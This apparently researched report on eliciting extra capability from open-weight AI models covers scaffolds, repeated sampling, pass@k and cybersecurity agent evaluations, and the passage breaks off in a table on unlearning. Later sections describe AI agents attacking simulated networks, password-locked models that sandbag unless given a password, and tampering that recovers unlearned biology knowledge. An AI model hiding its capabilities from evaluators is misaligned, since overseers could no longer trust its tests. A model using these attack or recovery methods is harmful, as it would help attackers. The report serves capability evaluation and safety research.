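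Those two scores come from different reasoning settings. At the same "high" setting, Astra's score rose from 54.8% to 99.9%, and the cost fell from about $40,700 to $18,800. At "low", the score rose from 17.5% to 98.0%.

OpenAI had already investigated the cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI was testing its own model, but ARC Prize's figures for Astra suggest the same conclusion.

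The Provider Adapter stopped discarding information that OpenAI had trained its models to use, but it didn't teach Astra how to play. This helps explain the disagreement about scaffolds. Strong models seem to need less guidance on how to work, but they can still do badly if the scaffold removes their memory or gives them tools they can't use well. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer can keep all of its reasoning, so they could fix this kind of fault without the developer's help.

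Programs can now search for better scaffolds too. *Raven* (2026) describes HarnessBank, which diagnosed an agent's failures and revised the scaffold around Qwen3.6-27B without changing the weights. The revised scaffolds raised average success on new tasks from all seven benchmarks tested, including Terminal-Bench 2, although the SWE-bench part had only 26 test tasks. *Meta-Harness* (2026) reports a smaller gain on Terminal-Bench 2, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% with the scaffold found by the search and 74.7% with a human-designed one. That is a difference of one or two tasks out of 89, and the search used the same benchmark.

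*Task-CoEvolve* (2026) reports another search, in which none of ten new scaffolds for DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat the 70.8% that the model scored on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Terminus 2, the starting scaffold. The researchers concluded that stronger models leave little room for improvement, but ten attempts are weak evidence for that when 29% of the tasks remained unsolved. Terminus 2 may already have suited the model unusually well. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a preview version of the model scored between 38% and 46% on the previous version of the benchmark, though scores from different versions aren't directly comparable.

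## Spending more computation on each task

A user can get better results from the same weights and scaffold by using more computation on each task.

### Longer reasoning, repeated sampling and search

The simplest option is to let a reasoning model write more before it answers. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, for example, have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. A user who runs the model can also block the signal that ends its reasoning, as Muennighoff and colleagues did with s1. But if the model misreads the problem at the start, it has to detect the mistake itself.

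In repeated sampling, a model attempts the same question several times, starting over each time. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A program then either takes the most common answer, which is called a majority vote, or uses a checker to find an answer that passes some test or the one that a second model scores highest.

Search compares unfinished solutions. A program has the model write several possible first steps, scores them, and has the model continue only the few with the highest scores. This wastes less computation on bad starts. But as Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, if the scoring discards every path to a correct solution, no later computation can recover it.

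### The chance of at least one success

Researchers usually report the results of repeated sampling as pass@k. To estimate it for one problem, they run the model *n* times and count the successes, *c*. They then calculate how often a random choice of *k* of those runs would include at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Suppose 3 runs out of 12 succeed. For one attempt, the formula gives 1 − 9/12, or 25%. For four attempts, there are 495 possible choices, and 126 of them contain only failures, so pass@4 is 1 − 126/495, or about 74.5%. A common shortcut is to treat 25% as the true success rate and calculate 1 − 0.75⁴, which gives 68.4%. With so few runs, the shortcut underestimates pass@4 on average.

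Models with the same first-attempt score on a benchmark can gain very different amounts from extra attempts, because pass@k is an average over all the problems. A model with a 25% chance of solving each problem on any attempt would solve about 68% of them within four attempts, while a model that always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest would stay at 25%.

Pass@4 counts a problem as solved if any of the four answers is right, but a user who can't tell which one is right has only a 25% chance of picking it in the example above. Some answers are easy to check. A proof checker can confirm a formal proof, and a security exercise accepts only the correct hidden string. A user with a medical question may have no such test.

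Pass@k can also reward guessing. Hariri and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b 80 attempts at each of 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge. The model was right 45% of the time, and its pass@80 was 82%. Most of these questions have about ten options, so random guessing would almost always produce the right answer within 80 attempts.

### The power law from 2024

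*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard description of how results improve with more attempts. The study sampled open-weight models up to 10,000 times per problem, or up to 250 times on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs.

| Model | Test | Fewer attempts | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (1) | 56% (250) |
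| Gemma-2B | CodeContests, contest programming | 0.02% (1) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH, competition mathematics | 0.27% (1) | 57% (10,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 82.9% (100) | 98.4% (10,000) |

The result for Pythia-160M, a tiny model, probably includes many lucky guesses. But when Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to easier school problems, they found valid reasoning in over 90% of them. On CodeContests, where lucky guesses rarely work, every Pythia model failed every problem, even with 10,000 attempts.

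For most models and tests, the share of problems solved at least once roughly followed a curve of this form:

share solved ≈ exp(*a* × *k*^*b*)

Both *a* and *b* are negative, so the share rises towards 100% more and more slowly. A curve through the two SWE-bench Lite scores has *a* ≈ −1.84 and *b* ≈ −0.21. It predicts 27% for five attempts, close to the 29.6% that Brown and colleagues measured. If the curve also held for larger numbers of attempts, reaching 80% would take about 24,000 attempts per bug.

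Five attempts with the DeepSeek model cost 3.6 cents per bug, while one attempt with GPT-4o cost 13 cents and solved 24% of the bugs. However, the benchmark's tests determined which attempts succeeded. Someone with a newly reported bug would first have to write a test for it.

### Gains and costs for recent open models

Reasoning models still gain from repeated sampling. Hariri and colleagues ran 20 configurations of open-weight models on 120 competition mathematics problems, with 80 attempts at each. The median score rose from 56.5% for one attempt to 82.1% for pass@80, which counts a problem as solved if any of the 80 attempts is correct. The best model on a single attempt, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, went from 75.6% to 91.7%, but a majority vote over its 80 answers reached only 78.3%. Choosing the answer whose words had the highest probability under the model lowered its score to 65.8%.

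On 186 newer problems, gpt-oss-20b scored 58.1% at low reasoning effort, 75.8% at medium and 81.7% at high, with a second model choosing among 80 answers to each problem. Going from low to medium effort helped much more than going from medium to high. At high effort, 16% of the attempts reached the 81,920-token limit.

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted the cost of every call to the model, including the calls that judged its answers. For each mathematics problem, the model wrote three answers and then chose one. For each programming problem, it wrote two programs, and the researchers kept the one that passed more of the examples in the problem statement. The table gives the accuracy and average cost per task for three of the five open-weight models they tested.

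| Model | Task | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Mathematics | 76.7%, $0.051 | 86.7%, $0.176 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Mathematics | 53.3%, $0.026 | 58.3%, $0.096 |
| GLM-5 | Mathematics | 65.0%, $0.175 | 68.3%, $0.618 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Programming | 99%, $0.013 | 99%, $0.027 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Programming | 91%, $0.025 | 97%, $0.052 |
| GLM-5 | Programming | 66%, $0.103 | 81%, $0.212 |

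There were only 60 mathematics problems, so luck could explain the smaller gains on them. Extra attempts were also not always good value. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, scored 95% on the mathematics problems in one attempt, at $0.103 per problem. In programming, GLM-5 with two attempts solved fewer problems than DeepSeek's model with one, and cost 16 times as much.

How the answer was chosen mattered a great deal. In another programming test, the five models wrote three programs for each problem, and at least one was right in 457 of 500 cases. When the models judged their own programs, they submitted a correct one in only 376 cases, partly because the judging step often returned no choice. Submitting the first usable program when that happened raised the total to 437. Running the programs on each problem's examples, instead of asking the models to judge them, raised it to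 453 and used less computation.

Agent tasks vary much more in price. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of construction-finance work, running an open-weight model five times on each of 40 tasks costs $0.78 to $2.98, or about 0.4 to 1.5 cents per attempt. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), GLM-5.2 attempts long AI research tasks at an average cost of $33 per attempt. Its headline score is based on the best of three attempts, so it costs about $99 per task.

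### Where the gains stop

**Voting can favor a wrong answer.** Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Ten attempts have a 97% chance of including the right answer, but the wrong answer becomes more likely to win the vote as attempts are added. In the 2024 experiments, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pass@k on MATH by 15.5 points, but the best method tested for choosing an answer gained less than one point.

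Polling different models helps less than it might seem, because they make many of the same mistakes. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes *n* correlated votes are worth:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *γ*)

Here *γ* is the correlation between voters. If it is 0.1, a thousand votes are equivalent to about ten independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

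*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports the opposite for repeated attempts by one model, with negative error correlations on every problem where they could be measured. But the paper's formula gives −1/(*n* − 1) for *n* attempts whatever the answers are, so it can't show whether the errors are shared.

Unit tests and model judges sometimes accept wrong solutions. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines this problem. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts are right, and a checker accepts all of those and 2% of the wrong ones. Only about a third of the accepted answers will be right (0.01/0.0298), however many attempts the model makes.

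When total time is fixed, making more attempts at each problem can lower a model's score. Nitarach ran OpenAI's gpt-oss models in a competition that allowed five hours on one H100 chip for 50 olympiad-level problems. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, that costs about 20 cents per problem. With eight attempts per problem and a weighted vote on the answer, gpt-oss-120b solved 39.3 problems on average. The smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 31 with eight attempts but only 26 with 32 attempts, because each attempt had less time.

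**Long histories and repeated work.** About 97% of the tokens in *CFAgentBench* were input, mostly history that the scaffold resent at each step. In *Beyond Compaction* (2026), letting a coding agent keep more than 120,000 tokens of history raised the cost sharply without improving accuracy. A limit of around 50,000 tokens cut the cost by up to two-thirds, but the agent had to reread code, and tasks took up to twice as long.

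Agents can also submit the same answer repeatedly. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ended a run after three equivalent submissions in a row. They tested closed models and counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they were not.

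Raising the token limit helped much more on some tests than on others. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though the study used only 12 of the problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points.

**Tasks with only one attempt.** Once an agent has sent a payment, it can't undo it and try a different approach. Yang and colleagues tested models on tasks in simulated apps where every action had lasting effects. Having the models draft several plans and choose one to carry out lowered the average success rate by more than 4 points. Some of the weaker models often failed to produce a usable plan or choice, so the test is poor evidence of how well choosing between plans could work.

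An agent could instead propose several actions at each step and choose one by vote. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports that on one set of web-browsing tasks, the success rate fell from 22.6% with one proposed action per step to 15.1% with 20. The votes were probably split between different wordings of the same action.

When a task allows only one attempt, reliability matters more than pass@k. Hariri and colleagues tested 20 configurations and found that the median share of problems solved on all 80 attempts was only 15%.

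### What a fixed budget buys as prices fall

Even if nobody improves the weights or the scaffold, cheaper computation lets the same money pay for more attempts. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes yearly jumps in performance from new chips and continuous gains from better software.

SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares chips running the same open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, at July 2026 costs. On one workload, a million tokens cost $1.41 on NVIDIA's B300 chip, 34% less than on the older B200. At those rates, $10 would buy about 7.1 million tokens on the B300, compared with 4.7 million on the B200. But the same workload cost nearly three times as much on NVIDIA's GB200 system as on the B200.

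Software can lower the cost of running a model on chips that people already own. NVIDIA says software improvements alone doubled the performance of its Blackwell chips, and gives gpt-oss-120b as its example. In October 2025, the company also claimed that the cost per token for gpt-oss had fallen fivefold within two months. These figures come from the company that sells the chips, but a fall of that size would buy five attempts for the price of one. In the 2024 experiment on SWE-bench Lite, five attempts raised the share of bugs solved from 15.9% to 29.6%.

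Larger estimates of falling prices usually don't measure the saving for someone who keeps the same weights. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, but this overstates that saving because it assumes the buyer can switch to a newer model. The rate of decline also depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3-fold on a harder one.

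A lower price can also make extra attempts worthwhile. DeepSeek charges about half as much outside peak hours. At that rate, three judged answers from V4.1 Flash cost $0.088 per mathematics problem instead of $0.176, which makes them cheaper than one answer from Opus 5.5, though still less accurate.

A developer can test for this effect before release. If it expects computation to become five times cheaper, it can run the model now with five times the usual budget to see what the model could do later at today's usual cost.

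## Cybersecurity experiments with better tools and fixed budgets

Many security tasks are easy to check, which makes repeated attempts especially useful. Researchers often test AI models with capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, security exercises in which the solver has to find a hidden string. An agent can tell at once whether it has found the right string, and a lucky guess is practically impossible. Real break-ins are often just as easy to check, because an intruder can see whether a protected file has opened.

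*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes attack agents unusually easy to improve after a model's release. Attackers also have a reason to pay for the extra computation, since ransomware alone brings in an estimated billion dollars or more a year. How much the computation helps depends on whether the target lets the agent start again.

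### Targets that reset and targets that remember

Someone looking for a weakness in a program on their own computer can restart it after every failure, or run a hundred copies at once. Wei and colleagues call such an environment non-stateful. A live login page, by contrast, may lock the account after a few wrong passwords, and the failed attempts may alert the owner. The researchers call this kind of environment stateful, because the effects of earlier attempts persist.

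Suppose an agent succeeds on 10% of its attempts. If the target resets after each attempt and the attempts are independent, the agent has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the target shuts the agent out after one failure, the chance stays at 10%. An evaluator therefore needs pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, for targets that reset, and the one-attempt score for targets that don't.

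Real targets don't fit neatly into these categories. An attacker may be able to practise on a copy of the software before trying the live system. An attacker who doesn't care which organisation they breach can also move on to another after each failure, which is close to repeated sampling even when each target retains the effects of earlier attempts.

The terms also vary between papers. McFadyen and colleagues use "stateful" to mean only that the environment keeps its state during a run, so they apply it to CTF tasks that an evaluator can restart at will.

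### Eight GPU-hours to improve a small model

Wei and colleagues, a team led from Princeton University, asked how much an attacker could improve an open-weight model on a small, fixed budget. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from 2024, and 8 GPU-hours on H100 chips, which cost less than $36 at Amazon's rates. They allowed no stronger teacher or outside information, so any gain had to come from the model's own work and feedback on whether each attempt had succeeded.

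The main tests used InterCode CTF, a set of 100 tasks from a competition for high-school students. The researchers dropped 10 broken tasks, used 54 for development, and held back 36 for the final test.

The researchers tried five methods. Three use computation during the attack: more attempts at each task, more turns within an attempt (the default was 20), and a prompt revised after each failure to include the model's own advice based on what went wrong. The other two, self-training and workflow refinement, use computation in advance. In self-training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own successful runs. In workflow refinement, the model repeatedly rewrote the part of the scaffold that controls its working loop, and the researchers scored each version on the development tasks.

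The paper reports how many tasks each version of the agent failed, averaged over repeated runs. Subtracting that average from 36 gives the number solved.

| Agent | Attempts per task | Tasks solved, out of 36 | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 10 turns | 1 | 17.3 | 48% |
| Original, 20 turns | 1 | 19.8 | 55% |
| Original, 30 turns | 1 | 20.9 | 58% |
| Self-trained, 5 passes through the data | 1 | 19.2 | 53% |
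| Self-trained, 10 passes | 1 | 19.4 | 54% |
| Workflow rewritten twice | 1 | 22.8 | 63% |
| Original, 20 turns | 10 | 29.0 | 81% |
| Prompt revised after each failure | 10 | 29.3 | 81% |

The paper's headline is that the agent improved by more than 40%. This is a relative gain over a one-attempt success rate of 0.58, so it means a rate of at least 0.81, or about 23 points more. (The table's 55% is for the same agent with the same 20 turns, apparently from a different set of runs.)

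The higher rate is a pass@k score, which counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. The original agent also solves about 81% of the tasks when it gets ten attempts, so nearly all of the headline gain comes from comparing several attempts with one. An attacker who can reset the target and try again would benefit from the extra attempts. For an attacker with only one attempt, the largest gain in the table is the 8 points from rewriting the workflow, and seven more rounds of rewriting did not increase it.

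With prompt revision, the agent solved 28 tasks in five attempts, while plain repetition needed about seven attempts to solve as many. By the tenth attempt, the difference between the two methods had shrunk to 0.3 tasks. Each revised attempt also used more computation, so the budget covered at most 15 of them, compared with 33 plain ones. Wei and colleagues still rank prompt revision as the most effective method under the fixed budget, but its lead over plain repetition looks small.

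For self-training, the researchers ran the agent once through the 54 development tasks, then fine-tuned the model on the 33 successful runs. This took 7.1 GPU-hours, most of the budget. According to the paper, the model trained for five passes did better than the original on the test tasks, regardless of the number of attempts. But according to the failure counts, the trained model solved slightly fewer tasks on a single attempt, so any improvement was probably small.

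Training for ten passes made the model's attempts less varied. The agent got stuck repeating the same output on 1.8 tasks per run, up from 0.9, and its score with many attempts fell. Training a model this way may slightly raise its score with one attempt but lower its score with ten attempts by more. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in Yue and colleagues' experiments with mathematics.

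Giving the agent more turns took much less compute than retraining it, but extra turns stopped helping at 40, after 2.5 GPU-hours. In one run with a limit of 60 turns, the agent began repeating itself at the fifth turn and did so until the run ended.

The high-school tasks also suited this model's level. On 40 tasks from Cybench, which come from harder competitions, the original agent solved 2.0 per run with 10 turns and 2.5 with 30. On 200 tasks from a New York University competition, it solved 5.1 with 10 turns and 6.8 with 30. Extra attempts helped on these tests too, but the model solved so few of the tasks that the 40% figure is almost no evidence about serious attacks.

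In other ways, the study probably understates what an attacker could do with the same weights. The agent could not browse the web or write replies longer than 1,024 tokens, and the researchers did not try reinforcement learning or distillation from a stronger model. They used simple methods to show that tests of the unmodified agent don't capture everything an attacker could do with it.

Few earlier tests had measured such gains. OpenAI counted up to 12 attempts per task in its published tests of o3, and Anthropic counted up to 30 in its tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but neither company varied the number of turns or let the agent revise its prompts, weights or workflow. At a minimum, Wei and colleagues want evaluators to raise the number of attempts and turns until scores stop improving, and to show that the scores have levelled off.

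### Adding tools to attack whole networks

A scaffold can also supply abilities that the model lacks. In their 2025 paper on the security agent EnIGMA, for example, Abramovich, Udeshi and colleagues claim that interactive tools, which stay open and accept one command after another, substantially help language-model agents find security vulnerabilities. According to Wei and colleagues, the paper did not vary the number of attempts or turns, so its claim is about the tools and not the benefit of trying again.

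*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of tools on much larger tasks. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 computers each. In every network, the agent had to move from machine to machine until it reached a valuable file or computer. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, five attempts at each network, with up to 75 minutes per attempt. A network counted as a success if the agent reached at least one valuable target in any attempt.

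The model succeeded in 3 of the 40 networks with a plain scaffold that let it write its own commands, and in 37 with Incalmo. In Incalmo, the model chooses broad tasks, conventional programs carry them out, and other programs record what the agent has found. No experiment cost more than about $15 in model use.

Both scaffolds had five attempts, so neither gained an advantage from extra tries. According to the paper's reliability figures, the agent with Incalmo succeeded on all five attempts in 28 networks and on one to four attempts in nine others, so its average success rate per attempt was between 75% and 88%. With the plain scaffold, the rate was between 1.5% and 6%. Incalmo would therefore have helped greatly even with only one attempt per network.

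However, reaching one target is a lenient measure of success. The agent reached every valuable target in only 9 of the 40 networks. In some of the others, it failed because it stopped after the first one.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Singer and colleagues tested ten closed models on ten of the networks. With the full system, each model succeeded in 6 to 9 of them. When they replaced the broad tasks with 19 smaller actions, no model succeeded in any network. Without access to the record-keeping programs, the models succeeded in one to five fewer networks. Small models with Incalmo did better than large ones with the plain scaffold.

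Much of the system's ability came from its conventional programs. When the researchers replaced all of them with agents run by Claude Sonnet 3.5, the system failed in all three networks they tried. When they replaced only one, the system could succeed, depending on which program it was. An older automated attack tool, with more than 1,000 built-in actions but no language model, was also largely ineffective on the ten networks. The jump from 3 to 37 therefore reflects what a model and expert-made tools can do together, and the model's developer could not have found it by testing the model with only a command line.

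Singer and colleagues provide little evidence about open-weight models. They mention in a footnote that DeepSeek and Llama 3 models failed to follow instructions and could not run commands correctly in the plain scaffolds, but they give no scores and report no tests of these models with Incalmo. Small closed models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded in most of the ten networks when using Incalmo, so an open-weight model of similar ability might too. All the networks contained known weaknesses and had no defenders.

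### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested newer open-weight models on harder tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It used two kinds of test to compare GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models released earlier.

Each narrow task tests a particular skill. The easiest of the 70 tasks in this comparison are for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest normally require ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and AISI averaged the success rates. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

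The longer test, called The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and stalled around step 11. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been one of the leading models in security.

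AISI concluded from these results that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier. In its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The four-to-seven-month range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which must have been more than seven months behind on the simulated network. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked security skill or because it could not manage such a long task.

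The lag compares different models, so it does not measure how much either open-weight model could improve without changes to its weights. AISI made no special effort to tune the open-weight models for the tests and says its results probably underestimate their maximum capability slightly, but it gives no measurement of the difference. In the software engineering experiments, changing only the scaffold shifted some open-weight models' scores by more than ten points. If tuning helped closed models just as much, though, the lag in months would stay about the same.

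A short lag also gives little warning of sudden jumps. In April 2026, the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest increases in security capability AISI had seen. AISI cautions that the four-to-seven-month lag cannot be used to predict when, or whether, open-weight models will match them.

AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) soon tested a stronger open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had done this before, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of their ten runs.

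A true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45% could plausibly produce one success in ten attempts. But even one success matters to someone who can reset the target and try again, so the average step is a poor guide to what they could achieve. K3 was much further behind on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, and never achieved the most serious outcome, being able to run any code an attacker chooses. The most capable models achieved this on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

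The two institutes tested the model before Moonshot published the weights, and the way the company hosted it limited which tests they could use. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since released the weights and that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits per weight, it would take up about 1,400 gigabytes, and holding it would require at least 18 of the 80-gigabyte H100 chips that Wei and colleagues used. Few individuals could run K3 on their own hardware, let alone retrain it.

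### Larger token budgets

A test can also underestimate a model by stopping it too soon. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, gave closed models 10 to 50 times the usual budgets on their private security tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and had the scaffold condense the history when it grew too long. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget exceeded 10 million tokens.

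Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points each. At the same rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

Models released in November 2025 made better use of the larger budgets than older models did. This may explain why Wei and colleagues' 2024 model gained nothing beyond 40 turns. Extra computation may therefore help a developer's next model even if it barely helps the current one.

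McFadyen and colleagues found the same pattern with ten closed models on 71 CTF tasks. Newer models solved harder tasks, solved them more reliably and used fewer tokens. The scores of all ten were still rising at 50 million tokens by the paper's generous definition, which requires a rate of only one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling. With five attempts at each of 71 tasks, two extra successes among the 355 attempts would meet that threshold.

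On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, probably because it could not complete any more steps, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off after completing most of them. AISI reports that the latest models also scored higher on its narrow tasks when they had more than 100 million tokens.

The most relevant evidence on open-weight models is in a footnote to the July study. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 narrow tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models. They therefore seem to benefit from larger budgets about as much as closed models of similar ability. The narrow tasks may soon be too easy to measure this benefit, because AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solve nearly all of the longest ones even with 2.5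 million tokens.

A high score on an unlimited budget can still describe an attack that nobody would pay for. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) therefore compares security agents at fixed levels of cost, and also finds that more computation improves their results on offensive tasks. Irregular proposes a simple measure, the cost per success:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

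If a run costs $46 and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $460. This cost per success should be high when the token limit is too low for the agent to finish, fall as the limit rises, and rise again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already failed. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their difficult tasks. The lowest point is roughly where an attacker who cares about cost would set the limit, although one with a very valuable target might go well beyond it.

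Open-weight models can change this calculation through price alone. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. One Opus 4.5 run costs as much as about 71 V4-Pro runs. On narrow tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. If the target can be reset, 71 attempts could make up for a low success rate, though they would not help with a step that V4-Pro can never complete.

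## Tests on models with hidden or withheld capabilities

AISI gave no figure for how far its tests underestimated GLM-5.2, and nobody knows the best score those weights could reach. Some researchers avoid this problem by hiding an ability they know a model has, then measuring how much of it each elicitation method recovers. Others leave a subject out of the training data and measure how much later training the model needs to learn it.

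### Abilities locked behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters on two kinds of examples. If the prompt contained a password, the example showed a good answer, usually from a version of the same model trained for the task. If the password was missing or wrong, the example showed an answer from a much weaker model. The finished model solves hard programming problems if the prompt contains the password, but otherwise programs badly.

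An evaluator without the password sees only the weak performance. The researchers know both scores, so they can work out how much of the gap a method closes:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 10% when locked and 60% with the password, a method that raises its score to 50% has recovered 80% of the hidden ability.

The experiments covered programming, competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One demonstration can't teach a model to program, so the training must have uncovered an ability the model already had. MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer contains so little information.

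Training on demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also restored performance in the other branches. Demonstrations in one area usually unlocked other areas even when each had its own password.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below the scores they got with the password, regardless of the number of examples. Evaluators who lack expert answers could therefore underestimate a model. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

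Reinforcement learning, tried in place of demonstrations, recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining bugs. In each of 50 rounds, the model wrote 640 answers and trained on the best 64. The method worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to learn from. When the locked model produced random text, there were no good answers to reward. Training on a few mediocre demonstrations first helped a great deal.

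### Why prompts recover less than training

A prompt changes a model's input but not how the model responds to that input. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to answer badly when the password was wrong or missing. The MMLU models also learned to ignore a correctly solved example in the prompt. Guessing the password is infeasible because there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe.

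Fine-tuning changes how the locked model responds. The model can already answer well but has learned a rule for when to do so. A few good examples probably weaken that rule, which takes far less training than learning the task. That would also explain why the model's answers improve in areas the examples don't cover.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) also used password-locked models to compare elicitation methods. O'Brien and colleagues list it among the studies that found fine-tuning on a few examples especially effective at bringing out latent abilities.

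Researchers can also make hidden abilities harder to recover. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a password-locked model with a second defence called circuit breaking, which trains the model's internal representations, as well as its words, to differ when the password is missing. The paper also uses prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Prefilling recovers part of the hidden ability without training or demonstrations, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can do it.

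### Changing the weights after unlearning

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after pretraining, which researchers call unlearning. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option biology questions that stand in for more dangerous material. Before unlearning, the model scored 70%, and guessing would score 25%.

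The researchers then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering (changes to the model's weights or internal activations). The table covers the six unlearning methods that left the model able to write fluently. The shares recovered use the formula above, with the original model's 70% in place of the password score.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning (%) | Best prompt attack (%) | Best tampering attack (%) | Share recovered by prompts | Share recovered by tampering |
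|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | about 5% | about 91% |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | about 30% | about 102% |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | about 18% | about 70% |
| RMU + LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | about 18% | about 84% |
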